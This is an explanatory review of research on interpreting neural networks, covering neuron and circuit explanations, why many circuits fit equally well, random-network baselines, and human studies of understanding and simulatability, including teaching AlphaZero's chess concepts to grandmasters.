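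Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show why it matters to look at both when a neuron fires and what it contributes. A neuron in one Llama model helps to produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, and the two occasions look unrelated until one sees what the neuron contributes. In at most about 1 percent of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so no single description accounts for a fact.

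In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9 percent. Larger models in a family need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models get larger, while the number rises from about 14,000 neurons in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At ten words per neuron, a reader would need some 190 hours to read the descriptions for a single token in the largest model. inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a block of neurons that is always on. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 8 to about 18 percent.

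Explaining one particular behaviour may take far fewer neurons than keeping the whole model running. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* cites Arora and colleagues (2026), who traced how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects and found circuits of neurons about as small and as faithful as circuits built from learned features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons are probably free of superposition but expects to find it in the stream of activity that carries information from layer to layer.

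The broader replies were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. This figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. Cammarata counts neurons to which someone can assign a function. Engineers can assign a function to every transistor on the MOS 6502, but a list of 3,510 correct labels would still not explain how the chip runs a program. Cammarata concedes that researchers do not yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

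Most of the work needed to meet Chalmers's standard remains to be done. A neuron for the Titanic shows that the concept is active, but not whether the model is representing that the ship sank, supposing that it didn't, or helping someone write a film about it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that people wanted to understand these models largely to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so it matters a great deal which texts the researchers used. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, and prompts designed to get around its safety training, and checking whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does.

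## Experiments on small neural networks

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large language model, so a researcher who finds one that passes a test can't tell how many others would also pass. In a network with only a few neurons, a computer can test every possible explanation. This shows whether, even in the easiest cases, only one explanation meets the usual criteria.

### Counting explanations by hand

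A common task in these experiments is exclusive-or (XOR), the rule for a stairwell lamp that is on when exactly one of its two switches is raised. A network for this rule can be small enough to check on paper. One neuron, S, outputs the number of raised switches. Another, B, outputs that number minus one, or 0 if the result would be negative. The lamp is on if S − 2B is greater than 0.5.

| Switches up | S | B | S − 2B | Lamp |
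|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | off |

Neural networks often contain several parts that could do the same job. Suppose this network has two copies of each neuron, and the lamp is on if S1 + S2 − 2B1 − 2B2 is greater than 0.5. To test a circuit, we keep some of the four neurons and set the rest to 0. Of the 16 possible circuits, seven follow the lamp's rule exactly. The four smallest of these each have one S and one B.

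Each of these four circuits can also be read in two ways. "S is at least 1" means that at least one switch is up, and "B is at least 1" means that both are. One reading is that the lamp is on when the first statement is true and the second is false. The other is that it is on when exactly one of the two statements is true. The readings would differ only if the second statement were true and the first false, which is impossible because at least one switch is up whenever both are. This gives eight explanations, all perfectly accurate and all using the same number of neurons.

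### Every candidate in a trained network

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in networks that had learnt their tasks from data. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, rules that turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and then listed every candidate explanation.

Experiments on small neural networks followed two strategies that researchers also use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then work out what each part of it computes. The second is to start with an algorithm and search the network for parts that could hold its variables. Researchers usually test whether a part matches a variable with an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, copy the part's activity from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

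Neither strategy led to a single answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarizes that the experiments found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that causally matched the same network. Sutter and colleagues point out that one algorithm can also match different parts of the same network. Choosing the smallest circuits doesn't help much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by Méloux and three others, reports that many incompatible circuits remained even among those that were both accurate and minimal.

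Suppose two engineers each receive a different one of these explanations. Both will predict every output correctly but disagree about what the neurons do. The criterion of inference equivariance compares only outputs with inferences, so by that criterion both understand the network equally well.

### Trying to break the tie

A 2026 sequence of online posts, "Which Circuit is it?", looks for a test that would settle such disagreements. The experimenters trained a network with two small hidden layers on XOR, adding random noise to its inputs, and then compared all its circuits.

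The experimenters first compared the circuits' outputs. Several circuits got all four combinations of inputs right, and many of these did not contain one another. Counting connections didn't single out one circuit either, since some perfect circuits had the same number of connections in different places. When the experimenters added noise to the inputs, every circuit began to disagree with the full network, but the two best, numbered 34 and 44, were still hard to tell apart. Testing inputs far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1, didn't distinguish them either.

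The experimenters then trained the network again without noise. This time the circuits' scores differed more, but different tests ranked the circuits differently. One circuit performed better under noise and another on extreme inputs, and some did better under noise than the network they were supposed to explain. Training on four correct answers had left the network's behavior between and beyond those points almost unconstrained, and each circuit behaved differently there.

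The second step was to change the values of individual neurons. Changing a neuron in the circuit should affect the circuit and the full network in the same way, while changing one outside it should not affect the network's output. With values from the neurons' normal range, circuit 34 matched the network's response slightly better than circuit 44, and both passed the test on outside neurons. Extreme values were less useful. Most circuits passed the first test, probably because these neurons level off at the extremes, and every circuit failed the second. Circuit 34 did better on average, but the difference was too small to convince the experimenters.

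That last failure is more informative than the ranking because it shows that neurons left out of a circuit can still change the behaviour if they are pushed far from their usual values. An explanation that mentions only the circuit is therefore reliable only while those neurons stay within a certain range.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, treats the whole circuit as one part and the rest of the network as its environment. The experimenters ran the network on an original input and an altered one, and copied activity from one run into the other.

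| Test | What they transplanted | What a good circuit should show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the circuit's original activity into the altered run | the original output returns | several perfect scores |
| Necessity | the circuit's altered activity into the original run | the original output disappears | several perfect scores |
| Completeness | the environment's original activity into the altered run | the original output does not return | circuit 34 alone scores highest |
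| Independence | the environment's altered activity into the original run | the original output stays | circuit 34 alone scores highest |

The tests on the circuit itself left several candidates, and the tests on its environment (the rest of the network) left one. Spare parts in the network would explain the difference. A circuit can be sufficient even when the network has spare parts, but those parts let the rest of the network produce the behaviour without the circuit.

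Even then, the experimenters had only settled which neurons belong to the circuit. Circuit 34 has several versions with different connections between the same neurons, and the leading versions all had the same scores. There is also no independent proof that circuit 34 is correct, because the experimenters knew that the network computed XOR but not how. And they computed the decisive scores for one network on only four inputs.

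### The price of a unique answer

The hand-built network shows why interventions help. In the version with one S and one B, if both switches are up and S is forced to 0, the sum becomes −2 and the lamp is off. The reading "at least one, and not both" predicts this correctly. The reading "exactly one of the two statements is true" predicts that the lamp will be on, so we can reject it, even though the two readings make the same predictions for every position of the switches when nothing is forced.

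Interventions also distinguish between the circuits in the version with two copies. Setting S1 to 1 while both switches are down turns the lamp on in the whole network, but any circuit without S1 implies that the lamp will stay off. The same kind of test rules out every circuit that lacks S2, B1 or B2, so the only remaining explanation contains all four neurons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for an even simpler system, in which two parts copy the same input and the output is true if either copy is. If we compare only outputs, either copy alone is a perfect explanation, and we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one because they are symmetric. If we can also set the value of each copy, only the explanation that includes both is correct.

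In these examples, we get a unique explanation by including every part that could ever matter. In a large network, such an explanation might be nearly as long as the network itself, too long to help a person understand it. Alternatively, we can treat S1 and S2 as one variable and B1 and B2 as another, and intervene only on both members of a pair at once. Causal abstraction allows this kind of merging. The explanation is then short again, but it no longer covers what happens if a single neuron fails.

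### Any algorithm in any network

Merging neurons is a simple way of translating a network's activity into an algorithm's variables. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, that any algorithm for a task matches any network if translations can be as complex as we like, concerns interchange interventions and assumes five conditions:

- someone could in principle number all the possible inputs, as one can with texts;
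- in every layer, different inputs produce different activity;
- for every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activity in that layer leads to that output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Because the activity in a layer identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute whatever the algorithm would have computed from that input and store the result in a separate slot. After someone changes the slot, the translation can produce a pattern of activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, since such a pattern always exists. The translation has to contain complete information about both the inputs and the network. Sutter and colleagues compare this to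 extreme overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data instead of learning a general rule.

The proof shows only that a translation exists, so the researchers also tried to find some. They trained small networks on a task that involved comparing two pairs of items and answering "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. (The lamp in the house next door to our stairwell follows the same rule, with raised switches in place of matching pairs: it is on when the number of raised switches is even.) They scored each translation by how often interchange interventions had the predicted effect. With linear translations, the fit with a natural two-step algorithm became much worse in the third layer. With nonlinear ones, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent finding about where the network stores its comparisons therefore depended on which translations the researchers allowed.

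They then applied the most complex translations to untrained networks with random weights and still scored over 80 percent. But one algorithm, which starts by copying the first item, remained at about 50 percent with every translation they tried. They attribute this to the translations' limited capacity. So the theorem is more general than what researchers can currently achieve in practice.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm stores whether the names appear the second time in the same order or in reverse, and picks the answer accordingly. Only the two larger models learnt the task. Yet with nonlinear translations, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly weighted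 models of every size.

In those cases the translation itself supplied the answer, much as an electrician who tells the guest whether each setting of the switches is "bright" leaves the guest nothing to infer. A further experiment supports this, because the translation mostly failed when the names in the test sentences weren't among those used to find it.

### Explaining networks that have learnt nothing

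In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict what the photographs showed. The analysis tested many places and did not correct for some passing by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers who explain neural networks have the same problem and a deeper one. The paper reports an experiment on BERT, an older language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, the activity of some parts was correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact off a network's activity, could also tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. A correction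 for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised versions of the network. If B is the number of random networks, and k of them score at least as well as the real one, the probability to report is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The authors tried this on three well-known kinds of result:

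| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| whether a film review is positive (BERT) | every layer does much better | no layer is clearly better |
| whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on (BERT) | much better | only the middle layers are clearly better |
| where a place lies on the map (Pythia) | much better | slightly better, most clearly in the last layers |

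The networks can still contain the information, since much of it is in the words themselves and random layers preserve it. In the third test, the model's initial representations of place names already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Comparison with guessing doesn't separate what the network has computed from what its input already contained, and an explanation of the network should concern what it has computed. By the same standard, the perfect matches that Sutter and colleagues obtained are no evidence about a trained model, because random models score just as well.

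How much an experiment shows about a neuron's role depends on which value replaces the neuron's own. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter when a small language model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to 0 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while setting 12 random neurons to 0 had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries, the answers didn't change. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer, and gave no sign of carrying information about a particular capital.

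### Explanations as estimates

Random networks can expose an empty explanation, but they can't decide between two good ones. For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the average height of a population as inferred from a sample. A researcher first has to declare three things: which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to score a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then

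L(e) = the average error of e's answers over the chosen questions

The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. If several tie for the lowest L, the task is non-identifiable, and the researcher should report all of them, not just the one the software happened to find. For a guest who predicts the lamp, the questions are the four settings of the switches, and L is the share the guest gets wrong. If we add questions about forcing S to 0, some explanations that had zero error no longer do. Adding questions can never enlarge the set of perfect explanations, so a researcher can't make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions.

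The paper distinguishes two sources of ambiguity. For probes, the usual source is that too many admissible explanations fit the available data, which calls for restricting what counts as an explanation. For circuits, it is usually that the network has several pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour, which calls for more varied interventions. We know which interventions to add in the small example with two copies, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network whose spare pathways become active only in certain situations.

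The proposal doesn't stop anyone from choosing questions that favour a pet theory, but it makes the choice visible. It also excludes studies of what people understand from its scope, although it suggests restricting the admissible explanations to those with few enough parts for a person to follow.

### Do we need a unique explanation?

One reply is that an explanation can be useful even if others are equally good. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and points out that it guarantees we could, with the right translation, control the network exactly as the algorithm says. If we cared only about one fixed behaviour of one network, it is hard to see what more we could ask for. But we usually want to know what a system will do in untried cases, and there the equally good explanations lead us to expect different things. Suppose a child can say whether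 two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, are alike in the same way. We can expect the child to succeed with arrows too if the child follows a general rule about sameness, but not if "sameness" is only our elaborate description of what the child does with those pictures.

The failure on unfamiliar names supports this view, since a translation that matched perfectly on one set of names was nearly useless on another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also cites supporting evidence from Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear translations to locate an algorithm's variables in a model. The variables they located helped predict whether the model would still get variants of a task right, for example when a question about prices switched to another currency. Good prediction on new inputs therefore seems to be a better test of an explanation than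 a perfect match on old ones. It rules out many contrived explanations, although it doesn't guarantee a unique one.

Someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to know about all the pathways that can produce it, which weakens the claim that control doesn't need a unique explanation. For example, an engineer who thinks S1 and B1 control the lamp might remove S1 to turn it off, but the other three neurons would still follow the lamp's rule perfectly. Researchers have seen the same thing in language models, where other parts compensate for the one they disabled.

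Others would require simple translations. The language-model experiments lend this some support, because linear translations improved roughly in step with the model as it learnt the task, while the most complex ones were nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this observation into a formal argument, and their linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear translations connect causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The simplest translations, which only rotate the space of activity, can't recover meaningful variables on more demanding tasks. Requiring simplicity therefore reduces the number of false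 explanations but also excludes some true ones.

Another response is that the many circuits might all be versions of one mechanism, as S1 with B1 and S2 with B2 are. Choosing between those two doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested this for circuits found using different but defensible analysis choices. The circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so at least in that case the ambiguity wasn't superficial.

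Combining criteria has been the most successful approach so far, but it also has the least evidence behind it. In the XOR network, singling out one set of neurons required tests of outputs, interventions and transplants together, and these still did not determine the connections.

### From tiny networks to language models

A tiny network is enough to refute the claim that a criterion always yields one explanation. If accuracy and minimality leave several candidates in a network that computes XOR, researchers can't infer from those criteria alone that a circuit in a large model is the only one. But a tiny network can't show how often this happens in practice. A large model has far more neurons from which to build alternatives, but it also has to handle far more inputs, each of which could rule some alternatives out.

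*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect many alternative circuits. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some must add up to almost the same result although they share few connections. If the model's answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences in the result don't change it. The theorem shows that such circuits exist, but not that the usual search methods would find them.

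Yavuz applied the exhaustive approach to real language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time, which have only 4,096 subsets. The idea came from a demonstration by Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed 18 selected neurons, the answer changed to "Simba", the character who has to be identified first to reach "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect.

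Yavuz tested similar two-step questions on three much smaller models, and replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. This switched the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. All 12 neurons were rarely needed. For the *Lion King* question, four were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each switch the answer. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred its original answer, and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was strong, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data. The counts are also minimums, because they leave out every neuron beyond the selected 12.

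The results also depend on how finely we divide a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined whether a task's circuit stays the same across examples and differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of large components stayed much the same across examples, but mostly because the same few components appeared in the circuits for every task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task, but varied so much between examples that no single circuit described the task as a whole.

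## Experiments on people who are given explanations

An explanation can match a neural network exactly without helping anyone understand it, so researchers have to give it to people and see what they can do afterwards. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies of search engines, recommendation systems and similar software. It notes that researchers often treat "explainability", "understandability" and "transparency" as the same thing, and use measures ranging from questionnaires and interviews to the share of answers people get right. These measures can disagree. The easiest is to ask people how well they understand, but people tend to overestimate their understanding.

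### How well people think they understand

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure. Each participant:

1. learnt to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding;
2. rated their understanding of how 48 things work;
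3. wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, showing how each step leads to the next;
4. tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation;
5. rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain than before. In two of the studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It differs from general overconfidence, because people overestimated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and how to cook pasta less.

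People may overestimate their understanding of mechanisms in particular because they mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that ordinary English encourages this mistake. Someone connecting a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A participant who can use a zipper might therefore give a high rating in good faith, and only later discover that the experimenter was asking about its mechanism. People may also count what they could easily look up as something they know, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* expects this to get worse as search engines and AI make information easier to obtain.

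Other researchers have found the illusion in children, in experts, and in people's views of how government policies work. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with a total of 607 participants. But there is evidence against the usual account of the illusion, which is that explaining a thing reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of that thing. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to rate six things, explain one of them, then rate all six again. In two of their three experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

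| Experiment | What people did between the ratings | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (six devices) | explained the thing they were rating | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | explained something else | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | copied out a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 (devices, nature, economics) | explained the thing they were rating | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | explained something else | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
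| 3 | copied out a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain a zipper made people less sure that they understood speedometers, which suggests a general loss of confidence more than the discovery of a particular gap. Copying out a text also lowered people's ratings of their understanding, by about half as much as explaining did in the second experiment, so a study without a control group will overstate the effect of explaining. In the third experiment, ratings for the thing people had explained dropped hardly more than ratings in the control group. In that experiment, 119 people finished the explaining version and 145 finished the copying version, so more people seem to have dropped out when they had to explain something, which makes the groups harder to compare.

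Studies of who is most prone to the illusion have had mixed results. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found a larger illusion for topics that people think they ought to know about. In their 2024 experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, some of them while memorising patterns and syllables under time pressure. Neither the social value of the topic nor the extra mental load had a direct effect on the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory task showed a larger illusion, but only in an exploratory analysis.

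All these studies compare one self-rating with another. A fall from 3.5 to 3.1 shows that people changed their minds, but they may have overestimated themselves both times, or underestimated themselves the second time. Rozenblit and Keil's question about the mechanism is more useful here because it has a right answer.

### Is the feeling evidence of anything?

Receiving an explanation can have the opposite effect on confidence from producing one, as participants in the preceding experiments had to do. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when something is explained to them, partly because they assume that understanding what happens means they also understand the underlying mechanism.

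In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence and accuracy of 455 participants who were shown heatmaps, which use colour to mark the parts of a picture that an image-recognition network relied on. On average, participants were 73 percent confident and 51.4 percent accurate. They gave a positive answer in about 70 percent of the cases where that was correct and about 67 percent of the cases where it was not, so their answers were almost unrelated to the correct ones. Visually impaired participants did about as well as the others but felt less confident. A colour scheme meant to be easier to see did not close the gap in confidence and sometimes widened it.

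Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the sense of understanding is only a kind of confidence, which people mistake for a sign of truth. Galen diagnosed melancholy as an excess of black bile, and presumably found this as satisfying as a modern doctor finds a correct diagnosis. Trout accepts that the feeling sometimes accompanies good explanations too, as when Darwin found natural selection "so satisfactory" as an account of the origin of species. But the feeling is evidence of accuracy only if it is more common with accurate explanations than with inaccurate ones, and Trout denies that it is.

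Historical examples can't settle whether the feeling of understanding is reliable, since anyone can pick more cases like Galen's or Darwin's. We need to compare the same people's confidence when they are right and when they are wrong. In a user study from *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), people looked at explanations of a system that identifies birds and rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale. With the paper's proposed method, confidence averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones. This difference counts against the view that the feeling is worthless. But in the experiment with the coloured bands, people's ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were perfect. The feeling seems to be some guide when explanations are good, but that is little help to people who can't tell whether an explanation is good.

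De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, replied that Trout's argument doesn't justify removing understanding from the theory of explanation. He defended a notion of understanding that depends on the people involved but still matters for knowledge. The experiments are compatible with this view, since they show only that the feeling of understanding is an unreliable measure of actual understanding.

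### Predicting what a system will do

In simulatability studies, participants see explanations of an AI system and then predict its outputs instead of giving ratings. This in effect tests inference equivariance on a small sample of inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) recounts that Hase and Bansal (2020) distinguished two versions of the test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, the participant gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed version of the input.

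In a forward test using the stairwell lamp, an experimenter might tell a guest that the downstairs switch is up and the upstairs switch is down, explain that the lamp is on when an odd number of switches is up, and ask whether the lamp is on. In a counterfactual test, the experimenter would tell the guest that the lamp is on with the switches in that position, and ask what would happen if someone also raised the upstairs switch.

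In early experiments, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on systems that classify texts and rows of data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. Colin and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested explanations of image classifiers on 1,150 people in three realistic situations, and found that the explanations helped much more in some than in others.

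Part of the difficulty is that participants have at least two ways to predict a system's output without learning anything about the system.

An explanation may give away the output that participants are asked to predict, as in "the words 'delicious' and 'refreshing' made this review positive". *ConSim* (2025) guards against this by splitting the experiment into phases. Participants first get a description of the task and sometimes a general explanation of the system. Then they study examples with the system's outputs and, in some versions, an explanation of each. Finally, they use what they have learnt to predict the outputs for new examples, which come without explanations.

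Participants may also match the system's answers because they know the right answer themselves and the system is usually right. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports a test with 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, chosen so that the systems classified 80 to 90 percent of them correctly. Someone who ignored the explanations and classified every text correctly would match the systems 80 to 90 percent of the time. Only the two to four texts in each set that the systems misclassified could show that this person had learnt how the systems differ from a competent reader. Participants first classified the texts without explanations, which gives a baseline, but a high baseline leaves little room for improvement.

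*Keeping Parts Honest* deals with this by scoring separately whether participants named the right bird and whether they predicted the system's choice. When the system makes a mistake, a birdwatcher may identify the bird but fail to predict the error. Someone who knows nothing about birds may understand the system better, because they can see from the explanation that it is using the wrong patch of feathers and predict the error.

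Because experiments on people are slow and expensive, many researchers now use a language model as the participant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such a model can answer without using the explanation. The birdwatcher's problem is worse here, because a language model may know the answers to far more questions than a human participant does. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has the better design in this respect because it tests people as well as language models, with and without the explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare the reasons a language model gives for its own answers with sentences that describe which parts of the input influenced those answers.

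Simulatability also differs from faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation can help people predict a model's outputs if it happens to give the right ones for the inputs they see.

### Prediction without reasons

Baer and colleagues found that some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it used. This leaves open whether those participants understood the AI.

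Suppose a guest believes that the stairwell lamp is on whenever any switch is up, and residents leave both switches up only 5 percent of the time. If an experimenter asks about 20 randomly chosen moments, the guest has about a 36 percent chance of getting every one right (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so a perfect score would be weak evidence that the guest has the correct rule. A single question about the position with both switches up would reveal the mistake.

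A good test concentrates on inputs for which the right reason and the likely wrong reasons lead to different predictions. Counterfactual simulation makes this possible because the experimenter can decide what to change, but it doesn't guarantee it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* notes that writing altered inputs by hand takes a lot of work, and researchers have increasingly used AI models to generate them. A model that changes inputs at random may rarely produce ones for which the predictions differ.

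To choose such inputs, the experimenter also has to know which wrong rules people tend to adopt, and could find out by asking for their reasons. Stating a reason still needn't be a requirement for understanding, although Hills's list of abilities makes it one, because people can be bad at describing what they know. It seems better to use stated reasons to predict what a person will get wrong, and then test those predictions.

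Like the guest who only counts switches, a participant may predict every output and still know nothing about how the system produces it. The studies above change a system's inputs, but they don't test whether participants can predict what would happen if someone changed its internal parts, for example by cutting a wire or silencing a neuron.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In most simulatability studies, people already have the concepts they need. For example, they know what a bird's beak is and only have to learn that the system uses it. The task is harder when a system uses concepts that nobody has.

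Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a self-taught network that plays chess better than any human. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations at each turn, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with inferior lines it had searched.

They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activity, written as a list of numbers v. If z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of an inferior one, then v has to satisfy

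v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. In other words, the preferred line contains at least as much of the concept as the inferior one, all the way through. (For a concept that AlphaZero is trying to avoid, the sign is reversed.) Among the lists that satisfy the condition, the researchers looked for one that is mostly zeros, so that the concept would contain little that was irrelevant.

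Most directions found in this way are useless or already familiar to chess players, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. The concept passed if this version learnt more from these positions than from the same training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Second, the concept had to be new, meaning that they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from games between humans. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both.

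They then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
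|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a more exposed square, then retreats it to the grandmaster's square when Black attacks it with a pawn. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally avoid because the queen is worth more than both together. White stands better after the sacrifice, but would lose if the pawn were still on its old square. The grandmaster solved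 none of the first four puzzles for the concept this puzzle illustrates, and two of the four new ones.

This is the most direct evidence so far that people can learn a concept from a machine and use it in new cases. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study is very small and call it a proof of concept. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten concepts whose scores changed would improve by chance about 5 percent of the time. The researchers randomly assigned different puzzles to the tests before and after the lesson, but four puzzles per concept are too few to even out differences in difficulty.

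More importantly, the experiment has no control group. Grandmasters who had just seen a dozen strange solutions may have begun to look for strange moves in general, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. That is a reasonable guess, but they could have tested it. In the machine half of the study they did use a control, comparing training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters who studied such positions would have shown how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

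It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learnt. The puzzles for a concept share a direction in AlphaZero's activity, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what two of their examples have in common in chess terms. They roughly describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends and improving the placement of one's pieces, but warn that this description may miss much of it. One grandmaster called an idea useful but "not natural", and another comment described a plan as "hard to spot" even after AlphaZero had shown it. These players may have acquired part of a concept that neither they nor the researchers can put into words.

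### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something we already know. They taught with examples instead, which worked because grandmasters are exceptionally good at picking up patterns from chess positions. Few people are that good at picking up patterns from the inner workings of a language model.

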